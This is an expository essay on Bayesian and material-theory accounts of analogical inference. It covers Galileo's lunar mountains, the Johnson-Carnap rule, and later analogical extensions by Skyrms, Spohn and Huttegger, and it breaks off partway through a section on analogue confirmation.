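# Bayesian models of analogical inference and the argument that inductive logic is incomplete

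## What is an argument by analogy, and what do the two theories say about it?

In an argument by analogy, the arguer points to ways in which two cases are alike and infers that a further feature of one also belongs to the other. Philosophers call the better-known case the source and the less-known case, about which the arguer draws the conclusion, the target. A pharmacologist who finds that a new compound affects mice as morphine does may expect it to share morphine's other effects. A judge may hold an engineering firm to a duty of care because an earlier court held a maker of ginger beer to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives both examples. Arguments by analogy are inductive, which means that their conclusions may be false even when all their premises are true.

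Since Aristotle, philosophers have looked for a way to tell good arguments by analogy from bad ones, and they still disagree about what makes the good ones good. Bayesians use probabilities to represent the strength of beliefs and evidence. They model an analogy as a relation among probabilities, in which evidence about the source raises the probability of a claim about the target. The philosopher of science John Norton holds that no general rules, including those of probability, can separate good analogies from bad ones in every case, and that an analogical inference is good because of some particular fact about the things compared. He calls this view the material theory of induction.

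### Galileo's mountains

In 1610 Galileo published his telescope observations of the waxing Moon, a case Norton discusses in detail in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021). The line between the bright and dark parts of the Moon was ragged, and small points of light appeared on the dark side, some way ahead of the line. As the line advanced, the points grew and joined it. Something similar happens at sunrise in hill country, where sunlight strikes the peaks while the plains are still in shadow, then spreads until both are bright. Galileo concluded that there are mountains on the Moon.

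He also worked out how high they are. Some peaks lit up while they were still more than a twentieth of the Moon's diameter ahead of the line. A ray of sunlight that grazes the surface at the line and continues to the peak forms a right-angled triangle with the Moon's radius and the distance from the Moon's centre to the peak. The mountain's height is the triangle's longest side minus the radius. Galileo calculated that the highest mountain was four miles high.

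In this argument the Earth is the source and the Moon is the target. The known similarity is the changing pattern of light and dark, and the inferred property is the presence of mountains. A logic textbook that George Joyce published in 1936 gives the bare form:

S1 is P.
S2 resembles S1 in being M.
Therefore, S2 is P.

Here S1 is the Earth, S2 the Moon, M the pattern of light and P the mountains.

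### Suggesting, making plausible, confirming

The comparison with the Earth may only have given Galileo the idea that the Moon has mountains. An analogy can be very useful in this way without giving a reason to believe the idea, since a lucky guess would have been just as useful.

An argument by analogy does more when it makes a hypothesis plausible enough to investigate. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley noted that a hollow charged shell has no electrical influence on what is inside it. Similarly, a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force on what is inside it, and gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Priestley suggested that electrical force does too. What people then knew about electricity was compatible with many other laws, so the analogy gave a reason to test this one first, and Coulomb's experiments later confirmed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of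 Philosophy treats plausibility in this sense as a yes-or-no question of whether there are sufficient grounds to investigate a hypothesis further, and the answer depends partly on whether anyone can carry out the test and cares about the result.

Evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability, however slightly. A hypothesis whose probability rises from one in a million to two in a million has been confirmed to some degree, but it may still not be worth investigating. An improbable hypothesis that is cheap to test may be worth investigating even before there is any evidence for it. Darwin had both ideas in mind in a letter of 1860. He wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he asked to be allowed to test the hypothesis against a large number of facts. The distinction matters because saying that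 a hypothesis is worth investigating does not give it a particular probability. The claim that an analogy makes a conclusion 70 per cent probable therefore needs a different defence.

### Bayes' theorem with small numbers

Bayesians start from degrees of belief, which they call credences and write as numbers between 0 and 1. Credences must obey the rules of probability, so a person's credences in a claim and in its denial must add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates a common argument for this with bets. Someone whose credence is 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so the person spends $105 to collect $100 and loses $5 whatever happens. Bayesians call credences that obey the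 rules coherent.

Now let H be a hypothesis and E a new piece of evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability of H before one takes E into account. The posterior, P(H | E), is its probability afterwards. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of finding E if H is true. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The denominator, P(E), is the overall probability of the evidence, which equals P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H).

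Let H be the claim that the Moon has mountains, and E Galileo's observation of the growing points of light. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an astronomer gives H a prior of 0.25 and thinks the chance of seeing such points is 0.84 if there are mountains and 0.12 if there are none. Then P(E) = 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 0.75 = 0.30, and the posterior is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. The observation confirms H by raising its probability from 0.25 to 0.7.

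A colleague brought up to believe that the heavens are perfect might agree about the two likelihoods but start from a prior of 0.05. The same observation then raises this colleague's probability only to about 0.27. A third astronomer starts at 0.5 and ends at about 0.88. The three reach different probabilities even though they all apply the theorem correctly.

This calculation has no term for the Earth and no step from the Earth to the Moon. Experience of sunrises on Earth helps to set the 0.84, because it taught people what sunlight does to mountains, and it may also have raised the prior slightly. Bayesians have built models in which observations of one kind of thing change the probabilities for another, but those models need more structure than Bayes' theorem alone provides.

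Timing is also a problem, because everyone already knew how the sun rises over mountains on Earth. If someone is already certain of the evidence, its probability for them is 1, and conditioning on it changes no other probability. The encyclopedia's entry on analogy gives this as one reason to doubt that an analogical argument can confirm anything in the Bayesian sense. Another is that a new hypothesis may have no prior to raise. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that a good analogy shows that a hypothesis is a serious candidate and so deserves a prior high enough for later evidence to raise, which would avoid both problems. If he is right, analogies mainly affect priors, and a Bayesian who relies on analogies needs a view about where priors come from.

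Bayesians have two main views on that. Subjective Bayesians, such as the statistician Bruno de Finetti, permit any coherent prior. They think none of the three astronomers started in the wrong place, though they hope that enough evidence will eventually lead such people to agree. Objective Bayesians, such as the physicist Edwin Jaynes, hold that there is one correct prior for anyone in a given state of information, and they look for rules to identify it. One such rule, the principle of indifference, is to spread credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. The choice between the two views matters a lot because coherence permits so many priors. Someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black, may coherently become either more or less confident that the next will be black, depending on their prior.

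### The material theory

Norton accepts Bayesian calculation where the facts of a domain supply the probabilities, as when a physical theory gives the chances of an outcome or a researcher has drawn a sample at random from a population. But he rejects the claim that probability is the logic of all inductive inference.

Norton starts from the point that an inductive conclusion goes beyond its premises, so for any inductive rule there are conceivable worlds in which the rule leads people astray. If past winters in some place have been snowy, one may reasonably infer that the next will be, provided that the climate there is stable. If the climate is warming, the same inference is bad. The difference is a fact about the climate, which one cannot find by studying the form of the sentences. Norton calls whatever makes an inference good its warrant. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*,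 Norton adds that the warrant does not depend on what the reasoner believes. People can infer well because of a fact they have never heard of, and badly because they trust a supposed fact that is false.

Some very general fact, such as the uniformity of nature, might still justify all good inductions. Norton replies that every attempt to state such a fact has produced something either false or too vague to use. These past failures do not prove that the next attempt must fail. Norton also has a separate theorem about the incompleteness of calculi of induction, which aims to show that no single calculus could suffice for all inductive inference.

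Arguments by analogy have a poor record. If we keep Joyce's form and Galileo's premises but replace "has mountains and seas" with "has mountains with ski resorts and seas with submarines", the premises are still true, but nobody would infer that there are ski resorts on the Moon. Whales live in the sea like fish, but they do not breathe through gills. Heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones much as a fluid would, and eighteenth-century physicists wrongly concluded that it was a fluid that could not be created or destroyed. Joyce saw part of the problem and required a causal connection between M and P. This requirement would not have prevented the physicists' mistake, because they had good reason to think that a heat fluid, if there was one, would cause the flow.

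Mary Hesse in 1966 and Paul Bartha in 2010 offered much fuller accounts, in which one weighs known similarities against known differences and asks how the inferred property is connected with the source's other properties. Norton objects that each repair introduces terms, such as "similar" and "causal", that need rules of their own, and that users of the scheme must still rely on intuition when they weigh one thing against another. In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) accepts that there is no universal schema and replies that neither he nor Hesse set out to provide one. The two sides therefore largely agree on that point but differ about what should take the schema's place.

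In Norton's theory, an argument by analogy depends on a fact of analogy, a true statement of how source and target are alike that licenses the inference from one to the other. For Galileo, the fact is that the same process produces the patterns of light and dark on the Moon and on the Earth, with opaque bodies casting shadows in light that travels in straight lines. Given this fact, the Moon's mountains and their height follow by geometry. The fact does not license an inference to ski resorts on the Moon, because ski resorts play no part in making the shadows. Galileo did not even need the comparison with the Earth. He could have started from the geometry, or, in Norton's example, from a person's head turning towards a lantern, where the light catches the tip of the nose before the rest of it. He used the sunrise because it was a convenient reminder of something his readers had all seen.

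If the fact of analogy is stated without qualification, the argument becomes a deduction, and the only risk is in accepting the fact. Galileo inferred that the moving dark patches were shadows because they moved as shadows do, and he had to assume that nothing else could make them move that way. But he also conjectured that a dense, optically active layer covers the Moon, which allows a rival explanation. Light grazing the surface would pass through a great thickness of this layer and might bend, producing bright points that were a kind of mirage. Norton therefore weakens the fact to say that the patterns are *likely* shadows. Bartha agrees that this analysis fits Galileo's argument very well, but denies that it fits the many analogies for which nobody can state such a fact in advance.

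### Where the 0.7 comes from

A Bayesian wants to know how probable the conclusion of an argument by analogy is. According to an earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry on analogy, John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability is 0.9 that the second has any further property of the first. By the same rule, seven matches out of ten would give 0.7. But there is no settled way to count properties, so anyone who wants a higher probability can count one similarity as three. Many similarities are also irrelevant. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent segments gather in groups as swans do.

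The 0.7 in the worked example was calculated from a prior of 0.25 and likelihoods of 0.84 and 0.12. Optics gives some guidance about the 0.84, and the 0.12 has to account for rival explanations such as Galileo's dense layer. The 0.25 is harder to justify. A subjective Bayesian can say that it is one astronomer's opinion, and an objective Bayesian that the right rule would have fixed it. Norton replies that the probability calculus cannot supply the prior, so it has to come from outside. If facts about the Moon warrant it, those facts license the inference; otherwise, the 0.7 is an artefact of the arithmetic. It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.7 comes from the source and the target, and how much from whoever chose the prior.

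## How can a system of probabilities learn about one kind of thing from another?

The calculation about the Moon's mountains had no term for the Earth. To include one, a Bayesian needs probabilities for a whole series of observations, some of the source and some of the target, so that earlier observations can change the probability of later ones. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that all inductive inference comes down to predictive probabilities, the probability of the next observation given the past ones, and he looked for the formula that a rational person would use to calculate them. His formula works well when all the observations are of one kind of thing, but it makes almost no allowance for analogy, and several philosophers have tried to repair it.

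### The Johnson-Carnap rule

Suppose someone draws balls from a bag, notes the colour of each and puts it back. After n draws, n_i balls have been of colour i. W. E. Johnson, a Cambridge logician, showed that a few assumptions almost determine the probability that the next ball will be of colour i. His proof was published in 1932, after his death, and had gaps. Carnap later reached much the same result without knowing of Johnson's work. *W.E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate* (Zabell, 1984) gives the complete proof.

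Johnson assumed exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations does not affect their joint probability. For example, red, red, blue is as probable as blue, red, red. He also assumed the sufficientness postulate, which means that the probability of red on the next draw depends only on how many draws there have been and how many were red, not on the mix of other colours. The proof also requires that there are at least three colours and that every finite series has positive probability.

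Write f_i(n_i) for the probability that the next ball is of colour i after a fixed number n of draws. Now compare two possible records of those n draws that differ in a single ball, which was of colour j in one record and of colour i in the other. By the sufficientness postulate, only the probabilities of i and j can differ between the two records. The probabilities of all the colours add up to 1 in both cases, so whatever i gains, j must lose:

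f_i(n_i + 1) − f_i(n_i) = f_j(n_j) − f_j(n_j − 1)

If there is a third colour, n_j can change while n_i stays fixed, and the equation still has to hold. One more ball of colour i must therefore add the same amount, b, to f_i at every count and for every colour, so f_i(n_i) = a_i + b × n_i for some constant a_i. With only two colours, n_j is always n − n_i, so the argument fails and one has to assume that f_i is linear.

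If b is zero, past draws make no difference to the next one and nobody learns anything. Otherwise, set α_i = a_i / b. Since the probabilities add up to 1, b must equal 1 / (n + Σα), where Σα is the sum of the α's over all the colours. That is already the rule, except that the α's might change as n grows. Exchangeability prevents this. After any record, red followed by blue must be as probable as blue followed by red. Writing out both products and comparing them for different records shows that the α's after n draws equal the α's after n + 1. So for every n:

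P(next is i | past) = (n_i + α_i) / (n + Σα)

The α's work like imaginary observations made before the real ones. With three colours and every α equal to 1, each colour starts with a probability of 1/3. After ten draws of which nine were red, the probability of red is (9 + 1) / (10 + 3), or about 0.77. Larger α's slow learning. All the α's must be positive if the series of draws can go on for ever. Negative α's describe draws without replacement from a finite bag, where each red ball drawn leaves fewer behind.

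Bruno de Finetti approached the same rule from another side. Suppose that a person's probabilities for an endless series of coin tosses are exchangeable. De Finetti proved that there is then exactly one prior μ over the possible chances p of heads such that, for any series of n tosses with h heads,

P(x_1, …, x_n) = ∫ p^h (1 − p)^(n−h) dμ(p)

This is his representation theorem. By this theorem, the person's probabilities are the same as those of someone who thinks that the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads, that the tosses are independent given this chance, and that μ describes how likely each value of the chance is. With more than two outcomes, p becomes a list of chances, one for each outcome, and the integrand becomes the product of the terms p_i^(n_i). If μ is a Dirichlet prior, the predictive probabilities follow the Johnson-Carnap rule, and the α's are the parameters of the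 prior.

Exchangeability alone guarantees some learning. Under exchangeability, observing an outcome never lowers the probability of that outcome next time. Haim Gaifman first proved this result, and Hill (2013) sets out a proof in *Reasoning by Analogy in Inductive Logic*. According to Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, the early Carnap regarded exchangeability as a requirement of reason for anyone with no evidence about order, whereas de Finetti regarded it as a personal judgement that already presupposes some knowledge of the situation. De Finetti could therefore replace it where it did not seem to fit.

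### Platinum, rhodium and a wheel of fortune

In the Johnson-Carnap rule, the probability of outcome i depends on the counts of other outcomes only through the total n. As di Maio (1995) points out in *Predictive Probability and Analogy by Similarity in Inductive Logic*, every observation of another outcome therefore lowers the probability of i by the same amount, whether or not that outcome resembles i. Suppose a wheel of fortune has four sectors, north, east, south and west, and every α is 1. After one spin that stops at north, the rule gives north a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. But if the wheel is biased towards north, then east and west should be more likely than south, because they are closer to north. Carnap wanted this result, and he stated a principle of analogy that if i is more similar to j than to k, then observing j should raise the probability of i at least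 as much as observing k would, whatever else one has observed.

Achinstein (1963), in *Variety and Analogy in Confirmation Theory*, proved that no function that meets Carnap's requirements can take account of analogy. His examples came from chemistry. Platinum and rhodium are similar metals, so learning that platinum conducts electricity should make it more probable that rhodium does.

Under the Johnson-Carnap rule, testing platinum does not change the probability that a sample of rhodium conducts. There are four possible outcomes: platinum that conducts, platinum that does not, rhodium that conducts and rhodium that does not. Let every α be 1, and suppose that the first sample is platinum and conducts. If the second sample is also platinum, the weights for conducting and not conducting are 2 and 1, so the probability that it conducts is 2/3. If the second sample is rhodium, the weights are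 1 and 1, so the probability is 1/2, the same as before any tests. It would still be 1/2 after a thousand conducting samples of platinum. Achinstein showed that a prediction about rhodium is the same whether the evidence is that platinum has the property, that oxygen has it, or that oxygen lacks it.

Hesse argued in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory* that restricting the rule to things of the same kind would limit it too much, because in practice two instances always differ in some respect that the observer knows about. If the two platinum samples come from different mines, and the observer records the mine as a further property, the probability drops from 2/3 to 1/2 for them as well. A user of the rule can therefore learn from experience only by ignoring part of the evidence, and Carnap required people to use all of it. Saying that the mine is causally irrelevant does not help, because people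 learned that from earlier observations, which also differed from one another in respects that somebody chose to ignore.

Hesse concluded that an adequate system must satisfy three conditions, which concern a source and a target that agree in some respects and differ in others. First, learning that the source has a further property must make it more probable that the target has it too, at least if the similarities carry enough weight. Second, this increase must grow with the weight of the similarities. Third, the target must be more likely to have the property after we learn that the source has it than after we learn that the source lacks it.

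The Johnson-Carnap rule does allow one weak sort of analogy. Hill and Paris (2013), in *The Counterpart Principle of Analogical Support by Structural Similarity*, consider claims that have the same form but concern different things and different properties. If the first three windfall pears someone picks up are all green, this suggests that the pears are uniform, and it should not make it less probable that the next three all have a maggot. Hill and Paris prove that Carnap's system, with equal α's, meets this requirement. But the principle does not help with rhodium, because it only forbids a fall in probability, and in some systems that satisfy it the probability never changes.

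### Mixing several rules

The philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested in 1993 keeping exchangeability and giving up the sufficientness postulate. The observer of the wheel uses four Johnson-Carnap rules at once instead of one. The rule for a wheel biased towards north has α's of 5 for north, 2 each for east and west, and 1 for south. The other three rules use the same numbers, rotated to favour east, south and west. Each rule starts with a weight of 1/4, so every direction has a probability of 0.25 before the first spin.

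After one spin that stops at north, Bayes' theorem raises the weight of the north-biased rule to 1/2, lowers the weights of the east and west rules to 1/5 each, and lowers that of the south rule to 1/10. Averaging the four rules' predictions with these new weights gives 0.40 for north, 0.22 each for east and west, and 0.16 for south. The probabilities of the other three directions have all fallen, but south's has fallen most, which is the effect Carnap wanted.

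The effect does not always persist after further spins. Hill reports a counterexample by the philosopher Roberto Festa. Suppose the wheel has stopped five times at south and five times at west. By Carnap's principle, north should be more probable after a further spin that stops at east than after one that stops at south, since east is next to north and south is opposite. With Skyrms's numbers, the probability of north is 0.065 after an east and 0.068 after another south. The south-biased and west-biased rules have nearly all the weight by then. East is next to south and opposite to west, so an east is strong evidence for the south-biased rule, which gives north its lowest probability.

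Festa found conditions under which mixtures of this type satisfy the principle for three outcomes, two of them close to each other and equally far from the third. He also showed that no such mixture can satisfy it for four outcomes arranged like those of the wheel. Hill holds that the failure in the example contradicts what any rational person would expect, but this is less clear. Anyone who thinks that the wheel has one of those four biases should draw the conclusion that the mixture gives, and the gap of 0.003 is small. One could equally conclude that Carnap's principle is too strong if it must hold after every possible record.

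Carnap and Wolfgang Stegmüller had already proposed a different mixture in 1959. It gives some weight to each of two hypotheses about a pair of properties, here the type of metal and whether it conducts. On the first, the properties are independent, and the Johnson-Carnap rule applies to each separately, so every conducting sample raises the probability that the next will conduct, whatever it is made of. On the second, the properties are connected, and the rule applies to their four combinations, as above. If the hypotheses have equal weight and the α's add up to 2 in each application, then after one conducting sample of platinum, the probability that a sample of rhodium conducts is 2/3 on the first hypothesis and 1/2 on the second. The evidence is equally probable on both hypotheses, so the answer is the average, 7/12 or about 0.58. Hesse proved that a natural extension of this mixture to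 three properties meets all three of her conditions, provided that neither hypothesis has a weight of zero.

Maher (2000) developed the idea further in *Probabilities For Two Properties* and supplied axioms for it. Huttegger doubts that it captures similarity in general. On this account, two combinations are similar if they share one of the two properties, so a prior that reflects similarity should put plenty of weight on chances concentrated on two similar combinations, such as conducting platinum and conducting rhodium. A prior can do this without giving any special weight to independence, and giving weight to independence doesn't guarantee it. For example, all of that weight could go to the case in which each of the four combinations has a chance of exactly 1/4. Maher also found problems in extending the system to more than two properties.

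In all these mixtures, the influence of similarity fades as observations accumulate. By de Finetti's theorem, an observation of one outcome under exchangeability can affect the probability of another only by changing the weights on the possible chances, and a long enough record determines those weights by itself. On Skyrms's wheel, for example, each of the four rules predicts direction i with probability (n_i + α_i) / 1010 after a thousand spins. The α's for any direction range from 1 to 5, so the four predictions lie within 0.004 of one another, and it hardly matters which rule has the most weight.

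### Giving up exchangeability

A more direct method is to include the counts of similar outcomes in the formula for outcome i. Ilkka Niiniluoto, Theo Kuipers and Domenico Costantini built systems of this type in the 1980s. In *Analogy and Inductive Logic* (1981), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn objected that Niiniluoto's two systems make probabilities depend on the order of the observations, and he saw no reason in analogy for this. In both systems, observing an outcome can also make it less probable next time. In the more general one, predictions do not settle at the observed frequencies, however long the record.

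Reichenbach's axiom, named after the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, requires that if the share of outcome i in an infinite series tends to a limit, the predictive probability of i must tend to the same limit. Spohn thinks analogy should never be strong enough to violate the axiom, and expects its influence to weaken with evidence until it disappears.

In Spohn's own system, similarity changes only the α's, not the observed counts. Each outcome loses part of its α when the observer finds things unlike it, and it loses more the less alike they are. The system satisfies Reichenbach's axiom and, unlike the Johnson-Carnap rule, it gives universal generalisations such as "there are no black swans" a positive probability. Spohn could not make it exchangeable, and its analogies are very weak. In Spohn's example, things can have or lack four properties, and the observer has seen one thing that has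 all four. If a second thing has the first three, the probability that it has the fourth is 0.607. If it lacks just one of those three, the probability is 0.506, and if it lacks all three, the probability is 0.505. A single known difference therefore removes almost the whole effect, which is close to the result that Hesse objected to in Carnap.

Spohn's system needs a distance between every two outcomes, two further numbers and a function that the user chooses, whereas Carnap's early system had only one free number. Four properties have sixteen combinations, which require 120 distances. Spohn also questions whether anyone has firm intuitions about how analogy ought to behave. If two things are already very different, we might expect them to differ again, or we might expect them to agree in something. Analogy could weaken with distance, like gravity, or strengthen with it, like the pull of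 a stretched spring. Spohn concludes that adding analogy returns inductive logic to the subjective view, in which each person chooses their own probabilities. According to the encyclopedia entry *Inductive Logic*, which predates Huttegger's work, no theory in Carnap's tradition had yet dealt successfully with analogy.

Huttegger has a different complaint about the systems of Niiniluoto, Kuipers and Costantini, which is that it is unclear what someone must believe about the world for them to be the right ones to use. The Johnson-Carnap rule follows from a list of assumptions, and a person can check whether they hold those assumptions. However, Huttegger does not accept Reichenbach's axiom as a general test. If the outcomes depend on one another, and continue to do so, the frequency of one outcome leaves out information that a good prediction should use.

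### Two coins

De Finetti had proposed a less drastic departure from exchangeability in 1938. Suppose one has two coins that look alike but are not the same. It would be odd to treat tosses of the two as interchangeable, but there is no harm in exchanging tosses of the same coin with one another. This is partial exchangeability: the order of observations within each kind of thing makes no difference, while it may matter which observations belong to which kind. A second representation theorem follows. For two coins, the probability of a record with h_1 heads in n_1 tosses of the first and h_2 heads in n_2 tosses of the second is

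∫ p_1^(h_1) (1 − p_1)^(n_1−h_1) × p_2^(h_2) (1 − p_2)^(n_2−h_2) dμ(p_1, p_2)

The prior μ now covers both chances together, and the analogy depends entirely on how μ relates them. If μ treats p_1 and p_2 as independent, tosses of one coin give no information about the other. If μ puts all its weight on cases where p_1 and p_2 are equal, the coins are interchangeable. Priors between these extremes represent analogies of varying strength.

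Suppose each coin's chance of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2, both values are equally likely at the start, and there is a 0.9 probability that the two coins have the same chance. One coin, the source, has been tossed so many times that nobody doubts its chance of heads is 0.8. The other, the target, has never been tossed. The probability that the target lands heads is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, compared with 0.5 without the source. More tosses of the source cannot raise this probability, because the remaining doubt is about whether the coins are alike, and tossing the source alone provides no evidence about that.

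Now someone tosses the target ten times and gets three heads. The probability of heads on the next toss falls to 0.22, compared with 0.20 without the source. The source raised the probability by 0.24 before the target was tossed, but raises it by only 0.02 after ten tosses. In a model of this type, the source's influence always fades as the target is tossed more, because the source provides no further information once the target's own chance is known.

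### Huttegger's theorem

Huttegger asked whether one could derive a rule in which the influence does not fade from assumptions as explicit as Johnson's. The rule keeps the form of the Johnson-Carnap rule and adds a term for the source. Let kind 1 be the target and kind 2 the source. Let N_1 and N_2 be the number of observations of each, and n_i1 and n_i2 the number of those that had outcome i. Then the probability that the next observation has outcome i, given that it is an observation of the target, is

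P = (n_i1 + β n_i2 + α_i1) / (N_1 + β N_2 + Σα)

where Σα adds up the α's for the target. The number β is the analogy parameter, and it sets how much an observation of the source counts towards a prediction about the target. The formula for the source has the same form, with α's of its own and an analogy parameter γ for the influence in the opposite direction. The two need not be equal.

Partial exchangeability does not in general permit such a rule. Suppose there are three outcomes, with every α equal to 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0, and we observe the target, then the source, then the target again. Suppose also that the source observation has outcome j. If the two target observations have outcomes i and then j, the probability of the series is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1.5/4.5, or 3/81, because the source observation makes j more probable when the target is observed again. If they have outcomes j and then i,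 the probability is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/4.5, or 2/81. The two series differ only in the order of the target observations, so partial exchangeability would require them to be equally probable.

Huttegger therefore weakens the condition. The full list of assumptions, for two kinds of thing and endless series of observations, is as follows.

- *Generalised partial exchangeability.* After any record, two successive observations of the same kind can change places without a change in probability. If there is one observation of the other kind between them, they can still change places, provided that its outcome differs from both of theirs.
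- *Modified sufficientness.* The predictive probability of outcome i for a given kind depends only on n_i1, n_i2, N_1 and N_2. The counts of other outcomes still do not matter, but the counts of i in both kinds now do.
- *Regularity.* Every finite series of kinds and outcomes has a positive probability.
- *Independence from future kinds.* Information about which kinds will come up later does not change the probability of the next outcome.
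- *Learning and number of outcomes.* Observations of the same kind are not independent of one another, and there are at least three possible outcomes.

These axioms imply that there are positive α's and non-negative numbers β and γ such that the two formulas hold after every possible record. In *Analogical Predictive Probabilities*, Huttegger (2019) presents the axioms as a natural extension of Carnap's for situations that call for a strong kind of analogical reasoning, and discusses their limitations.

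Some of the theorem's assumptions rule out cases one might hope to cover. If the kinds are two medical treatments and doctors choose the next treatment based on the last result, then the treatment a later patient will get is evidence about how the present patient will fare, so independence from future kinds fails. The theorem also requires at least three outcomes, so it does not apply as it stands even to Achinstein's metals, which either conduct or do not. With only two outcomes, the sufficientness postulate is empty and the theorem needs a further assumption, as the Johnson-Carnap rule does.

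The rule can be modeled with urns. Each kind has its own urn, which holds balls labeled with the outcomes in proportion to the α's. Each observation of a kind is a draw from its urn, after which the ball goes back with another of the same label. If the draw was from the source's urn, a ball with the same label but weight β also goes into the target's urn.

β can be read as a measure of analogy because it is greater than zero exactly when a single observation of the source with outcome i makes i more probable for the target. With three outcomes and every α equal to 1, the probability of i after one such observation is (1 + β) / (3 + β), so a person who would move from 0.33 to 0.43 has a β of about 0.5. The theorem leaves open where that judgement should come from. β cannot exceed 1 if we also require an observation of the target to be at least as informative about the target as an observation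 of the source. Huttegger also allows a reading in which the kinds are two sources of information about the same thing, and a β above 1 then means that the second source is more reliable than the first.

Suppose there are three outcomes, every α is 1, and nobody has yet observed the target. Of ten observations of the source, nine had outcome i. The probability that the first observation of the target has outcome i is then (9β + 1) / (10β + 3). The first column of figures in the table gives this probability for four values of β. The other columns add observations of the target, 30 per cent of which had outcome i.

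| β | Source 9 of 10, no target observations | Source 9 of 10, target 3 of 10 | Source 900 of 1,000, target 300 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

When β is 0, the source has no effect on the prediction. When β is 1, each observation of the source counts as much as one of the target, and the prediction is 0.77, as it was for the balls in the bag. Ten observations of the source count as much as one of the target if β is 0.1. The evidence is the same in all four rows, so the range of predictions in the first column, from 0.33 to 0.77, is due entirely to β.

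The last column shows the persistence. After a thousand observations of the target, someone with a β of 0.5 still gives i a probability of 0.50, though it has turned up only 30 per cent of the time. This is because observations of the source have kept pace with those of the target. If they had stopped at ten, the prediction would be 0.30 for every β in the table except 1, where it would be 0.31 at most. The source's influence persists only in that each observation of it keeps the same weight relative to one of the target.

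In the model of the two coins, doubt about whether the coins were alike held the prediction at 0.74, however often the source had come up heads. In Huttegger's rule, by contrast, a small β slows the transfer without limiting it. With β at 0.1 and no observations of the target, 10,000 observations of the source, 9,000 of them of outcome i, give outcome i a probability of 0.90. If the target remains unobserved, any β above zero eventually brings the prediction to the source's frequency. A person who doubts whether mice are a guide to human beings at all therefore cannot express that doubt by choosing a small β, because enough observations of mice would overcome it.

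Huttegger accepts that the rule violates Reichenbach's axiom and defends this by arguing that the kinds may continue to depend on each other. If both kinds keep turning up in steady proportions, the prediction for the target tends towards a weighted average of the two frequencies. But coherent people are also certain that, in the long run, their predictions for the target will on average match its frequency. The target's frequency can equal a weighted average of itself and the source's frequency only if the two frequencies are the same. So anyone who uses the rule with a positive β is certain from the start that source and target will have the same frequency in the long run. The last column of the table therefore describes something that this person thought would not continue forever.

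That is a strong assumption about platinum and rhodium. Huttegger suggests that a common cause of conduction might produce a lasting dependence between metals. But if the cause is constant and gives each metal a fixed chance of conducting, partial exchangeability is enough, and evidence about one metal should stop mattering to predictions about the other once the other's chance is known. Huttegger's other example, a medical trial in which environmental factors influence the results for both men and women, fits better. The factors may keep changing during the trial, so a result in one group can give information about conditions that also affect the other. Huttegger does not claim that this is the only legitimate analogical logic. The appropriate one depends on whether the person thinks the dependence between the two kinds will last.

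## Can Bayes' theorem show that evidence about the source confirms a claim about the target?

The models built on counts suit long series of observations, such as draws from a bag or tests on samples of metal. Many arguments by analogy rest on less evidence, perhaps a few known similarities or a single experiment on a stand-in for the target. To represent such an argument, a Bayesian has to show that the evidence about the source, E, raises the probability of the claim about the target, T, so that P(T | E) > P(T). The mathematics is short, and most of the dispute is about its assumptions.

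### Evidence that everyone already has

If a person is already certain of some evidence, conditioning on it does not change their probabilities. An argument that only collects known similarities, as Priestley's did, therefore cannot raise the probability of its conclusion for people who have already taken those similarities into account.

In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2019), Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues read Bartha's 2010 book as arguing that the known similarities belong to background knowledge, so even the best analogical argument can only show that a hypothesis deserves a non-negligible prior. In *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022), Nappo and Cangiotti attribute to Bartha the narrower claim that analogical arguments often rely on old evidence and provide no confirmation when they do.

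Bartha's later work fits the narrower reading. In *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, Bartha (2022) distinguishes three grades of support. Plausibility is a non-negligible prior probability, incremental confirmation is confirmation in the usual Bayesian sense, and strong confirmation raises the probability above some threshold. Analogies can provide any of the three. An archaeologist who interprets an ancient object by comparing it with a similar one from a living culture usually shows only plausibility. Experiments on mice can incrementally confirm a hypothesis about human disease, and tests on model ships can strongly confirm predictions about full-sized ones.

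Salmon confined the role of analogy to setting priors. In *A causal approach to analogy*, Pietsch objects that a prior matters less as evidence accumulates, while some analogies provide highly reliable evidence. The case for limiting analogy to priors is stronger in pure mathematics, where there may be no new evidence to collect. Nappo and Cangiotti (2023), in *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy*, hold that similarity to a more familiar area can still rationally inform a mathematician's prior for a conjecture.

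The problem does not arise when researchers run a new experiment on the source, because nobody is certain of the result beforehand.

### A factor that source and target share

Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter, in *Confirmation Based on Analogical Inference*, discuss a new antiviral compound that physicians try on rats before they give it to any human being. Let E be the finding that infected rats recover, and T the claim that infected people would recover too. Let X be the claim that the immune systems of rats and people share the features on which the compound depends. Suppose that the rats are informative about people only because they are informative about X. In other words, E and T are independent given X, and also given not-X. Then:

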